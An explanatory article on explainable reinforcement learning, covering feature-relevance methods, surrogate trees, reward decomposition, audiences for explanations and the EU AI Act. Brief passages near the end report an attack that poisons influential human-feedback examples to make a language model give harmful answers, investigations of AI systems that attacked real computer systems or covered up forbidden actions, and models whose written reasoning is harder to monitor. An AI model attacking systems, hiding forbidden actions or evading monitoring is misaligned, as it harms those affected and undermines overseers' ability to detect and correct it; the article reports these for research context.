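# Explainable reinforcement learning: its place in explainable AI, its audiences and its feature-relevance methods

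## Explainable AI and reinforcement learning: the basic ideas

Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL) is the branch of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) that tries to explain the behaviour of agents trained by reward. Such an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and changes its behaviour to increase later rewards. Engineers have trained agents this way to play Go and Atari games, grasp objects with robot arms and control traffic signals. Many of these agents need explaining because they store what they have learned in deep neural networks, which output actions without giving reasons for them.

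### Why people call a deep network a black box

A deep network passes its input through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored weights, adds up the results, applies a simple non-linear function to the sums and passes the output to the next layer. Anyone with the file can read every weight, but the network is still hard to understand because it has so many weights and its layers are nested. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, describe hundreds of layers and millions of parameters, and Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, attribute the opacity to the nested non-linear structure. The effect of one input depends on the values of the others, so no single weight can be read as the importance of that input.

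As of 2026, researchers disagree about how well the term "black box" fits neural networks. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a collection of research on language models, opens by saying that nobody really knows how these models work internally. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed at a full account of the mechanisms, but Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that over the past year the team has shifted towards work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is far more hopeful and argues that researchers can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. If that is right, these models are less opaque than the term suggests, but knowing what each neuron responds to is still some way short of knowing why a system made a particular decision.

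Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define an explainable AI as one that produces details or reasons that make its functioning clear to a given audience. The most concrete use of such reasons is finding faults. Samek and Müller describe a winning entry in the PASCAL VOC image-recognition competition that recognised horses by a copyright watermark. The watermark was on many of the horse photographs, but neither organisers nor participants noticed for years. The entry also recognised boats by the water around them and trains by the rails. Its reliance on watermarks could not be detected from accuracy on the test images, because those images had the same watermarks.

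Explanations also serve to justify decisions. A bank that lets a system refuse loans must be able to give the reasons for a refusal, if only to show that they are lawful. Samek and Müller find a right to explanation in Articles 13, 14 and 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, though they add that its practical form was still unclear. Puiutta and Veith (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, quote a passage that does mention an explanation of the decision reached, but it comes from recital 71, in the regulation's preamble.

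Papers on explainable AI often invoke trust but seldom define it. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) calls trust warranted if it comes from the system's actual ability to do what people rely on it for, so that making the system worse would lower the trust. If users trust a program because of its attractive interface, their trust is unwarranted even if the program happens to be good, because making its predictions worse wouldn't change their trust. An explanation method should therefore lower people's trust in a bad system, as well as raise their trust in a good one.

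Some researchers want explanations because they might learn from them. In the second game of AlphaGo's match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program played a move that an expert called "not a human move", and the move decided the game. Observers had to work out its purpose from the later play. Samek and Müller hope that explanations could reveal similarly unfamiliar patterns in medicine or materials science, where knowing which features a prediction relied on often matters more than the prediction itself.

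### A cart, a pole and the vocabulary of reinforcement learning

The cart-pole task is a simple way to introduce the terms. An agent pushes a cart along a frictionless track to keep a pole hinged on top of it upright. Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* documents the version in Gymnasium, a widely used library of practice tasks.

At each step the agent observes a *state*. The state consists of *features*, which here are the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity (how fast it is tipping). Farama Foundation's *Basic Usage* gives a sample opening state that rounds to 0.012, −0.010, 0.023 and 0.015. The cart is almost at the centre and drifting slowly left, while the pole leans about 1.3 degrees to the right and is tipping further.

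The agent then takes an *action*, a push of fixed force to the left or right, and receives a *reward* of 1 for each step, including the last. The episode ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps.

A *policy* is the rule that turns a state into an action, or into a probability for each action. It can be an instruction such as "push towards the side the pole leans to", or a neural network with four inputs and two outputs.

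Researchers call this setup a Markov decision process if the next state depends only on the current state and action. If the agent can't observe the two velocities, the condition fails, because a snapshot of a tilted pole looks the same whether the pole is falling or coming back up. Researchers call this harder case a partially observable Markov decision process.

The agent's aim is a large *return*, the sum of its future rewards with later ones counting for less:

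G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the pole falls after three steps. The return from the start is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. If the pole never fell, the return would be 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, the highest possible return for this γ.

The designer could have chosen another reward, such as the option in Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* that gives 0 for each ordinary step and −1 for the step on which the agent fails. The same three-step run then has a discounted return of −0.81. Longer runs still score better because discounting shrinks the penalty for a later failure, but the return now measures only that penalty, so any explanation of it would also have a different meaning.

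Nobody knows the return in advance, so the algorithms work with averages. The *state value* V(s) is the expected return from state s when the agent follows its policy. The *action value* Q(s, a) is the expected return when it takes action a first and then follows the policy. The *advantage*, Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better an action is than the policy's average choice. In the sample state, if pushing right had a Q of 9.5, pushing left had a Q of 8.5, and the policy pushed right 80% of the time, V would be 0.8 × 9.5 + 0.2 × 8.5 = 9.3. Pushing right would then have an advantage of 0.2, and pushing left an advantage of −0.8.

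Q-learning, a standard algorithm, arrives at such values by correcting its estimates after every step. If the estimate for pushing left is 8.5, the push earns a reward of 1, and the best action in the next state has an estimate of 9, then the new target is 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1. With a step size of 0.1, the algorithm moves the old estimate a tenth of the way to the target, to 8.56. Deep reinforcement learning keeps the estimates in a neural network, since a table with a row for every possible angle and speed would be endless. After enough of these corrections, the agent can balance the pole, but the procedure doesn't record why it pushes left in one state and right in another.

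### Kinds of explanation

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and finds no agreed way of classifying them. Still, a few distinctions from explainable AI appear in almost all of the literature.

A *local* explanation accounts for one decision, such as the push to the right in the sample state. A *global* explanation describes the policy as a whole, for instance by stating that the agent attends to the pole until the cart nears the edge of the track. According to Puiutta and Veith, a local explanation can lead a user to trust one output, and a global one to trust the model.

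People can understand a *transparent* policy from its own form, such as a short list of rules or a small decision tree. Other authors call such policies "intrinsic" or "interpretable by design". By the strictest standard of transparency that Barredo Arrieta and colleagues describe, a person must be able to think through the whole model, so a system with too many rules fails even if each rule is simple. A *post-hoc* explanation comes from a separate procedure applied after training to a policy that may be opaque.

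*Model-agnostic* methods need only the agent's inputs and outputs, while *model-specific* methods work with only one type of model. Puiutta and Veith observe that post-hoc methods are usually model-agnostic. There are many exceptions, such as methods that compute gradients (the rates at which the output changes with each input), which need a model whose derivatives they can calculate.

### Convincing and correct are different properties

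A bar chart explaining the cart-pole agent's actions could give nearly all the weight to the pole's angle even if the agent acts almost entirely on angular velocity. Most people would still find the chart convincing, because they would watch the angle themselves.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's *plausibility*, which is how convincing it is to people, from its *faithfulness*, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. Faithfulness is also commonly called *fidelity*. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that is plausible but not faithful. They consider this possibly the worst case. A judge given no explanation would at least know that one was missing.

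Jacovi and Goldberg reject human judgment as a test of an explanation's fidelity to the model, because people who could judge fidelity would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Better performance by users does not prove fidelity either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier whose explanations highlight random content words when it is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, although none of the highlights would reflect how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg hold transparent designs to the same standard, since the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" must also be checked.

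A simplified explanation must leave something out, so it probably cannot be perfectly faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose grading explanations by their degree of faithfulness instead of labelling them faithful or unfaithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis from November 2026, still describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem, because nobody can observe the model's reasoning directly and the available substitutes rest on different assumptions.

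### Feature relevance in general form

Feature relevance is a large family of post-hoc methods. Given an input with n features and one chosen output, these methods give each feature a score, so the cart-pole agent's input gets four scores. Saliency maps display these scores over an image, and Shapley values are scores computed with a rule from game theory. Other papers call the scores feature importance or attribution.

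Before using any of these methods, someone has to choose which of the agent's outputs to explain, because different outputs can give opposite answers. Suppose that the pole is at 11.9 degrees and falling so fast that it will pass 12 degrees whatever the agent does. Both actions then earn one last reward, so Q is 1 for each of them and V is 1, compared with about 10 when the pole is steady. The pole's angle explains most of this drop in V, so a display that reads "pole angle: very important" would be true of V. It would be false of the preference between left and right, because both advantages are zero and there is no preference to explain.

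Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, divide the outputs that can be explained into behaviour (what the agent does), outcomes (what follows from it, such as the return) and predictions (estimates of what will follow). They illustrate the difference with a car that steers by road signs, each giving a direction and a distance. At the first junction, the car follows a sign to the right. The left-hand route is equally long, so the sign's direction affects the car's behaviour but not the distance it travels. The distances on the signs never affect the steering, but an onlooker could use them to predict how far the car has to go. They criticise earlier work for often leaving unclear which of the three it was explaining.

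The other decision is how to remove a feature. The usual way to test whether a feature matters is to remove it and see how the output changes, but a network with four inputs needs four numbers and can't accept "unknown" as one of them. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, analyse 26 removal-based methods and list 14 ways to remove a feature, from setting it to zero to training a separate model without it.

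The choice of replacement value can change even the sign of a score. For example, a toy policy computes 2 × angle + angular velocity and pushes right when the result is positive. In the sample state this gives 2 × 0.023 + 0.015 = 0.061. Setting the angle to zero lowers the result to 0.015, so the angle scores +0.046 in favour of pushing right. But zero is not a neutral value here, since it describes a perfectly upright pole. If the angle is instead replaced with its average over the agent's past, say 0.03, the result rises to 0.075 and the angle scores −0.014, which counts against pushing right. Both calculations are correct, but they compare the same lean with different alternatives.

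The same problem arises with images. Some methods remove part of an image by blurring it, but Covert and colleagues object that a blurred mountain is still recognisable as a mountain.

Many methods average over many values of a missing feature instead of substituting a single one, but researchers disagree about which values to use. One option is to draw them from all the recorded data, regardless of the other features. This can produce combinations that never occur, and the model's output on an impossible state may mean little. The other option is to draw only values that occur alongside the known features. Covert and colleagues prefer this option as the only one consistent with the axioms of probability. However, it can give credit to a feature that the model never uses. For example, if a model outputs its first feature and ignores its second, but the two are always equal, knowing the second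 alone reveals the output. Beechey and colleagues report that other researchers prefer the first option for this reason. The objection seems decisive for someone who wants to know what the agent computes, but someone who wants to know what information the agent's behaviour carries may well prefer the second option.

Gradient-based methods measure the effect of an infinitely small change in each feature, rather than the effect of removing it. For the toy policy, the gradient is 2 for the angle and 1 for the angular velocity in every state, whether the pole is upright or about to fall.

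After both decisions are made, the effects of many removals must still be combined into one score per feature. Beechey and colleagues describe two versions of the car at the junction. The first follows the direction on the sign and guesses if it cannot see it. The second turns right if it sees either the direction or the distance, and otherwise guesses. Suppose one item is hidden at a time. Hiding the direction lowers the first car's chance of turning right from 1 to 0.5, so the direction correctly gets all the credit. The second car turns right whichever item is hidden, so both items score zero, even though it would guess without them. Shapley values deal with such cases by also counting the effect of hiding several features together.

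## What explaining an agent adds to explaining a classifier

Researchers designed most explanation methods for classifiers, which assign a label such as "horse" to an input such as a photograph. A policy looks much like a classifier if we treat the state as the input and the action as the label, and researchers have applied many of these methods to reinforcement learning on that basis. But a policy resembles a classifier much less over a whole episode than at a single step.

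### How the branch formed

Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) trace the interest in explaining agents to the XAI programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency, in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières's survey has the same title). DARPA formulated the programme in 2015, and the research ran from 2017 to 2021 (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*). Its aim was AI systems that end users can understand and "appropriately" trust (Gunning and Aha, *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*).

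The programme's plans included agents before the research began, although Milani and colleagues say it started with a narrower focus on supervised learning (learning from labelled examples) and later took in reinforcement learning. David Gunning's August 2016 slides for prospective bidders list autonomy as a challenge problem alongside data analysis. In the autonomy task, an operator assigns missions to autonomous systems that have learned their policies in simulation, and the systems explain their behaviour in an after-action review.

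Puiutta and Veith knew of no other overview of explainable reinforcement learning when they wrote theirs in 2020. Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2020) found in *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that most methods suited one particular task, often in games or robotics, and did not extend easily to others.

Saulières's review of more than 250 papers appeared in October 2026, though its selection stops at 2024. The survey by Milani and colleagues discussed 49 papers, but the difference between the two reviews is a poor measure of growth because they selected papers differently. Milani and colleagues sampled from 92 candidates and included only single-agent work whose authors named explainability or interpretability as a goal. Saulières also includes methods built for other reasons, including 8 of the 20 works on policies that divide a task into subtasks.

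Saulières counts 176 works that explain a whole policy, 90 that explain single actions and only 13 that explain a sequence of actions. Saulières thinks so few explain sequences probably because of the influence of classifiers, where the only things to explain are a single decision or the whole model.

### Where the comparison with a classifier fails

Labelled photographs come with the right answer, so a developer can look up a classifier's mistakes and try to explain them. The cart-pole agent's pushes have no such labels, and the reward scores only the push the agent made, not the one it could have made instead. A developer therefore has to compare the two actions to find a mistake before explaining it. Puiutta and Veith cite research suggesting that people also explain things by comparison, answering "why X?" through an often unspoken "why not Y?"

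The reason for an action may also lie well in the future. In the mountain-car task, a car has to reach a target on a hill to its right. Puiutta and Veith reproduce a rule that Liu and colleagues extracted from a trained agent. Under this rule, the agent pushes the car left while it is climbing the left-hand slope, which makes sense only as preparation for the final rush to the right. Liu and colleagues also scored the features, giving velocity 377 and position 171. Even if both scores are right, nobody could work out from them that the car takes a run-up.

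Madumal and colleagues dealt with delay more directly by using a graph of which actions affect which quantities. If a user asks why an agent playing the strategy game StarCraft II did not build barracks, the explanation uses the graph to link what the agent built instead, a supply depot, to its goal of destroying enemy units and buildings. This method takes some extra work because, as Saulières notes, the researchers defined the causal model by hand.

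An agent's actions affect the states it meets later, whereas a classifier's answer to one photograph has no effect on the next. Any explanation method that needs a sample of typical states, for example to replace a missing feature, therefore depends on the policy that produced the sample. Data from early training include states that the agent reached while it still played badly. Puiutta and Veith suggest that this is probably why, in tests by Liu and colleagues, decision trees that gave equal weight to the whole training history played worse than the tree Liu's team proposed.

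Memory also complicates explanation. An agent that can't observe the pole's velocity has to keep track of earlier angles. Many such agents use a recurrent network, which carries memory from one step to the next. Scores for the current features then leave out what the agent remembers. Koul and colleagues converted such networks into finite-state machines, small diagrams of internal states and the moves between them. Milani and colleagues warn that the conversion can merge states with different meanings. They add that the agent acts as if it followed the diagram but doesn't work that way internally.

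Some designers avoid the need for memory by giving the agent several recent images at once. Liu and colleagues gave an agent playing the game Flappy Bird four consecutive images. The important patches in the first image showed the location of the bird and the pipes, while those in later images mainly showed the bird's location and velocity. The same object can therefore matter for different reasons in different images.

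Finally, an action value includes the value of the state as well as the advantage of the action. A feature can therefore affect the value without affecting the choice, as with the pole that was sure to fall. If hiding the pole's angle lowered the Q of both pushes by 2, the angle would score 2 for each push, although the agent's preference between them would not change. A standard classifier partly avoids this because it turns its raw scores into probabilities that sum to 1, and adding the same amount to every raw score doesn't change those probabilities.

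Some agents have separate networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates values. Heuillet and colleagues point out that such agents have more than one model to explain. This combination of choosing actions and estimating values is one reason to distinguish behaviour, outcomes and predictions, as Beechey and colleagues do.

### Five ways of sorting the methods

The surveys classify methods by different criteria, and each puts feature relevance in a different place. The most recent scheme besides Saulières's is in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025), which classifies methods by what an explanation identifies as important. SHAP, which appears in the table, is a widely used method for approximating Shapley values.

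| Survey | Basis for sorting | Categories | Place of feature relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puiutta and Veith | Scope and timing | Global or local, intrinsic or post-hoc | Feature contributions are local, saliency maps post-hoc |
| Heuillet and colleagues | How the explanation arises | Transparent or post-hoc | Saliency maps are post-hoc |
| Milani and colleagues | Part of the agent explained | Feature importance, learning process and decision process, policy level | Feature importance, which also includes decision-tree policies |
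| Saulières | What is explained, then how | Policy, sequence or action, each with its own methods | Action level, and also policy level when SHAP scores cover many states |
| Cheng and colleagues | What the explanation singles out | Feature, state, dataset or model | Feature level |

The surveys give opposite classifications of reward decomposition, which splits an agent's reward into meaningful parts. Puiutta and Veith classify it as post-hoc and global, while Heuillet and colleagues classify it as transparent and local. The second classification seems better because the designer has to split the reward before training and each resulting chart compares actions in one state.

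Decision trees also fall into different categories depending on the taxonomy. Milani and colleagues place them under feature importance, since a tree shows which features lead to each action. Saulières places them at the policy level because their main product is a readable policy, which can then be used to explain any single action.

Feature-relevance methods also fall into more than one category. Some networks contain attention modules, which weight parts of the input differently. Designers build these modules in before training, but the weights can be drawn as a heat map afterwards. Saulières counts 15 works that use attention among the saliency maps, while Heuillet and colleagues discuss an agent with self-attention under transparent methods. Saulières places Shapley values at both the action level and the policy level, and Cheng and colleagues add a version that credits training examples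 instead of features.

None of these schemes has become standard, largely because they classify methods by different properties: when an explanation is produced, how much it covers and what it is about. Every method has all three properties, and many produce several explanations at once. A decision tree is a global explanation, for example, and the path through it for one state is a local one. Scope and timing apply to any method, but they come from work on classifiers and include no categories specific to rewards or training history. The schemes made for reinforcement learning do include them, but their categories overlap more.

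Researchers have also been under little pressure to agree on a common scheme. Such a scheme would be most useful to someone choosing between methods that do the same job, and so far few researchers have compared methods in that way. Of the 238 papers that Saulières places directly within the field, only 55 compare their explanations with those of another method.

### Trees, reward charts, highlights and counterfactuals

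Several alternatives to feature relevance present something other than a score for each input. One is a surrogate, a simple model trained to imitate an opaque one, most commonly a decision tree. A researcher runs the trained agent, records its states and actions, and fits a tree that predicts the action from the state. VIPER, a method by Bastani and colleagues, concentrates on states where a wrong action would lose a lot of reward. Milani and colleagues give its measure of this loss as V(s) − min Q(s, a), the state's value minus the value of its worst action. In the cart-pole example this is 9.3 − 8.5 = 0.8. If the pole is certain to fall whatever the agent does, the gap is zero, and the tree does not need to match the agent's action in that state.

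Trees can also yield feature scores. Puiutta and Veith report that in the tree Liu and colleagues fitted for the cart-pole agent, the pole's angle had an influence of about 30,500, the cart's velocity 8,100, the cart's position 7,200 and the velocity of the pole's tip 3,000. These scores describe the tree, and they apply to the network only as far as the tree imitates it well. The imitation is weakest in states the agent seldom visited, because the tree has few examples of them.

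A surrogate that performs well enough can replace the network, and it then describes the acting system exactly. Verma and colleagues partly achieved this with short programs that drive a simulated racing car. The neural network set faster laps, but the programs steered more smoothly, coped better with noise and blocked sensors, and did better on tracks they had not been trained on. For such a task, giving up some speed for a readable controller seems reasonable.

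Reward decomposition explains an action by what the agent expects to gain from it. The designer splits the reward into types, and the agent learns a separate Q for each type. The separate values add up to the ordinary Q, provided that all of them assume the same policy. Suppose a warehouse robot can take a short route through a busy aisle or a longer route around it, with these expected returns:

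| Reward type | Short route | Long route | Long minus short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 9 | 7 | −2 |
| Collisions | −4 | −0.5 | +3.5 |
| Energy | −1 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Total Q | 4 | 5 | +1 |

The robot takes the long route. Juozapaitis and colleagues, who introduced the method, call the last column a reward difference explanation. They also define a minimal sufficient explanation, which keeps only the most important reasons. Here the lower risk of collisions is enough alone, because its advantage of 3.5 outweighs the combined disadvantage of 2.5. The chart is easy to read and, unlike feature scores, concerns the agent's actual objectives. But it does not show what the robot detected in the aisle, and nobody can produce it for an agent that has already learned from a single undivided reward.

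A strategy summary is a short selection of clips of the agent acting. The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm by Amir and Amir selects the states with the largest gap in value between the best and worst actions, max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a), and adds the moments before and after for context. The gap is 9.5 − 8.5 = 1 in the cart-pole example and zero when the pole is sure to fall. Important states often resemble one another, so a second version compares each candidate with the most similar state already in the summary and keeps the more important of the two.

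Summaries suit a person who wants an impression of the whole policy but has no time to watch hundreds of episodes. However, the choice of clips favours extreme situations. Milani and colleagues also object that in a complex environment the clips may be too far apart in time for viewers to connect them. The clips show only what the agent did, so viewers have to work out why it did it.

Counterfactual states come closest to feature relevance, and Saulières puts them in the same group. A counterfactual state is similar to the real one, but the agent would have acted differently in it. The toy policy introduced earlier pushes right when 2 × angle + angular velocity is positive, and this sum is 0.061 in the sample state. If the pole leaned half a degree to the left instead of 1.3 degrees to the right, the sum would be slightly negative and the policy would push left. Changing the angular velocity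 from 0.015 to −0.047 would have the same effect. Both counterfactuals are correct, and which is the smaller change depends on how one compares angles with angular velocities.

With images, drawing a believable alternative is a further problem. Olson and colleagues trained one network to strip a game screen of the information connected with the agent's choice, and another to redraw the screen for a different choice. Saulières reproduces a case from the maze game Ms. Pac-Man in which this method drew a screen without Ms. Pac-Man on it. A later method by Huber and colleagues kept her at least partly visible, in a safe part of the maze. Even a believable screen may show a situation the agent could never reach. Gajcin and Dusparic avoid this by searching for a sequence of actions that leads from the real state to the alternative one. Only five works in Saulières's review use counterfactual states.

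### Language models trained by reward

Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning, for instance with a reward based on which answers people prefer. The text so far is the state, and the next token (a word or part of a word) is the action. Each token the model writes becomes part of its next input, and the reward may come only when the answer is complete, so these models differ from classifiers in much the same ways as the cart-pole agent.

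The literature on explainable reinforcement learning covers language models only thinly. Saulières's scheme has no category for them. Cheng and colleagues include them, but call explaining reinforcement learning in language models an open challenge. They discuss these models mostly among dataset-level methods, which are methods for finding the training examples behind a behaviour.

One such method, the influence function, estimates how the model's parameters would change if one training example were given more weight or removed. Cheng and colleagues report that influence functions perform poorly on language models and give three possible reasons: the calculation needs rough approximations for models that large, training may stop before the parameters settle, and a large change in the parameters need not produce a large change in behaviour. The third would remain even with unlimited computing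 power. They also describe how an attacker can use dataset-level explanations to identify the most influential examples in human-feedback training and poison a small share of them to make a model give harmful answers.

Researchers who study the internals of language models usually call their field interpretability, and their questions have moved closer to those of explainable reinforcement learning. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could try to solve directly. Lindsey, describing a similar change at Anthropic a year later, mentions investigations of AI systems that had attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Such investigations often require finding out what a model was "thinking" when it acted,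 or which parts of its situation drove its decision. Feature-relevance methods are meant to answer a question close to the second one for game-playing agents.

Language models can write out their reasoning, which could make them easier to explain than other agents, but Lindsey worries that this written reasoning is becoming less useful. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team therefore works on monitors that inspect a model's internal activations.

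Both fields use some of the same mathematics. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved "Jacobian lens", which reads out the concepts a language model represents in its middle layers. The lens averages Jacobians (tables of gradients) over many positions in a text. The new version groups similar activations, calculates a Jacobian for each group and largely discards the groups that give poor readings. It also uses layerwise relevance propagation, which other researchers developed to trace a classifier's output back to its input. In early tests, the new version recovered the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier lenses. However, the lens identifies concepts inside the network, whereas a feature-relevance method would score the words of the prompt.

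## Who asks for an explanation, and for what purpose

An explanation that helps one person can be useless to another, because people differ in what they already know. *Explainability in reinforcement learning* (Krajna, Brcic and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a man with lung problems who lives near a waste incinerator. Someone who knows where he lives needs to hear that burning waste releases particles that reach deep into the lungs, while someone who already knows about the particles only needs to hear that he lives near an incinerator. Krajna and colleagues also expect that doctors would want explanations in medical terms and that patients would probably prefer everyday words.

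For this reason, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues made the audience part of their definition of explainable AI. They also object that DARPA's definition covers only understanding and trust, and leaves out purposes such as fairness and the search for causes.

### Five audiences and nine goals

*Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Heuillet and colleagues, lists five audiences in a table adapted from a diagram by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues. Domain experts, such as doctors and insurance agents, use the model in their work. They want to know whether to trust it, and they may hope to learn from it. People affected by the model's decisions, labelled "users" in the table, want to understand their own situation and check that the decision was fair. Developers, including researchers and product owners, want to improve the product. Executives want to know whether the company complies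 with regulations and what its AI systems do. Regulators want to certify and audit the model.

The scheme gives each audience some of nine goals:

| Goal | What the audience wants | Who pursues it |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | To know whether the agent will act as intended | Experts, people affected |
| Causality | To know whether a pattern the agent has learned is one of cause and effect | Experts, executives, regulators |
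| Transferability | To know whether the agent would also work on another task | Experts, developers |
| Informativeness | To know what the agent is doing and how its output bears on their own decision | All five |
| Confidence | To know whether the agent behaves stably and reliably | Experts, developers, executives, regulators |
| Fairness | To know whether the agent treats people equitably | People affected, regulators |
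| Accessibility | To understand the agent, and have a say in it, without technical training | People affected |
| Interactivity | To put questions to the agent and respond to its answers | Experts, people affected |
| Privacy awareness | To know what personal data the agent holds or could reveal | People affected, regulators |

Trustworthiness differs from confidence, because an agent can behave very stably while doing something its designers never intended. Different goals also call for different kinds of explanation. Heuillet and colleagues point out that a saliency map showing where a network recognises a dog reveals little about privacy.

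The scheme works well as a checklist, but parts of it look arbitrary. All five audiences want informativeness, so that goal doesn't distinguish them. Executives have to check compliance, yet their listed goals don't include fairness or privacy awareness, which many regulations cover. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues based the original on a literature review, so it mostly reflects what researchers think each audience wants.

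### Five questions about an insulin dose

Suppose an agent recommends insulin doses to people with diabetes. Before each meal it observes the patient's blood glucose, the carbohydrate in the meal, the insulin still active from earlier doses and the serial number of the insulin pump. Its reward grows with the time that glucose stays in a healthy range, and dangerously low glucose brings a large penalty. The policy is a neural network, but for meals like this one it happens to behave like a simple formula:

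dose = carbohydrate / 10 + (glucose − 6) / 2 − active insulin

Carbohydrate is in grams, glucose in millimoles per litre and insulin in units. This evening the agent recommends 4 + 2 − 2 = 4 units. In the average state in its records it would recommend 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5 units. A feature-relevance method that replaces each feature with its average gives these scores:

| Feature | This evening | Average | Score |
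|---|---|---|---|
| Carbohydrate | 40 | 10 | +3 |
| Glucose | 10 | 8 | +1 |
| Active insulin | 2 | 0.5 | −1.5 |

The formula only adds and subtracts, so the scores sum to the whole difference of 2.5 units. The serial number is not in the formula, so its score is zero.

**The developer** wants to know whether the agent uses anything it should ignore. Relevance scores can show this if they are faithful to the network. If the serial number clearly affected doses across many patients, the developer would have found a fault much like the horse classifier's reliance on a watermark. However, the developer should not replace the serial number only with values that occur alongside the known features. Each number carries information about one patient's usual meals, so it could get credit even if the network ignores it.

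**The doctor** asks whether the agent allowed for the insulin still active and whether 3 units would have been safer. The scores show that active insulin lowered the dose, but a doctor who overlooks the comparison value could mistake the score of −1.5 for the full deduction. The agent deducted 2 units for active insulin, and the score is smaller because the average state already includes a deduction of 0.5. The second question concerns the patient's glucose over the next few hours, which scores for the dose don't measure. The action values of 3 and 4 units would be more useful here, ideally split by reward decomposition into time in the healthy range and the risk of a dangerous low.

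**The patient** asks, "What could I change so that I need less insulin?" The scores again give part of the answer by pointing to the meal. But the +3 compares 40 grams with 10, and the patient may be considering 20. The formula gives 2 units for that meal, but the patient doesn't have the formula, and a real network might not follow one. Saulières recommends that the field look at algorithmic recourse, a set of methods for showing people how to get a different output from a classifier. Karimi and colleagues improved on earlier versions by minimising the effort of a person's actions instead of the change in the features. This suits the patient, who can eat less but can't take back insulin already injected. Saulières found only one work on explaining agents that drew directly on this idea.

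**The hospital manager** asks whether patients will have fewer dangerous lows if the hospital buys the agent. Relevance scores can't show this, so the manager needs results from patients. The scores could be perfectly faithful to an agent that harms people.

**The regulator** asks whether the agent can ever give a dangerous dose, and whether it treats any group of patients worse. Relevance scores help very little here, because they describe the decisions that someone has examined, and the dangerous one may not be among them. Saulières suggests borrowing from model checking, which tests a program against stated properties, such as never taking an action its users consider dangerous. If the agent also observed the patient's sex, a large relevance score for sex would be a warning of unfair treatment, but a score of zero would not rule it out, because body weight could stand in for sex, or the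 same rule could suit one group less well.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act places most of its duties on the provider, who develops a system or puts it on the market, and on the deployer, who uses it. For the insulin agent, the provider might be a manufacturer and the deployer a hospital.

The European Commission's *Article 13*, which gives the wording as of 27 July 2026, requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must cover accuracy, foreseeable risks and, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, an unofficial guide for engineers, links explainability techniques to these provisions. Relevance scores would help meet the requirement on explaining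 output, but they could not satisfy Article 13 alone because they include no accuracy figures or account of the risks. The words "where applicable" also suggest that some systems could comply without any such method.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system while it is in use be able to interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it, and remain aware that people tend to rely too much on such output. Relevance scores could plausibly count among the "interpretation tools" that the article mentions, but they do not enable overseers to override or stop the system. A convincing but unfaithful chart might also make a doctor more likely to accept a wrong dose. Experiments with users are needed to test whether explanations have that effect.

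Neither article applies yet. Under *Article 113*, the duties start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for products under the safety laws listed in Annex I. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties to these dates. Its preamble cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities' procedures.

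The later date would almost certainly apply to the insulin agent. The International Bar Association's *AI based medical devices* explains that an AI medical device counts as high-risk under Annex I if an outside body has to assess it. The duties may have been reduced by 2028, because the Omnibus allows the Commission to limit AI Act requirements where product law already gives equivalent protection. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* also describes a Commission proposal of December 2025 that would exempt medical devices from the Act's high-risk requirements, although the Commission could add specific rules later.

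Of the three, only the European Commission's *Article 86* gives a right to the person affected. A deployer that bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system must, on request, explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The insulin patient probably has no such right, because the agent comes under Annex I. A patient whose health insurer used AI to set the premium would have a better claim, because Annex III covers that use.

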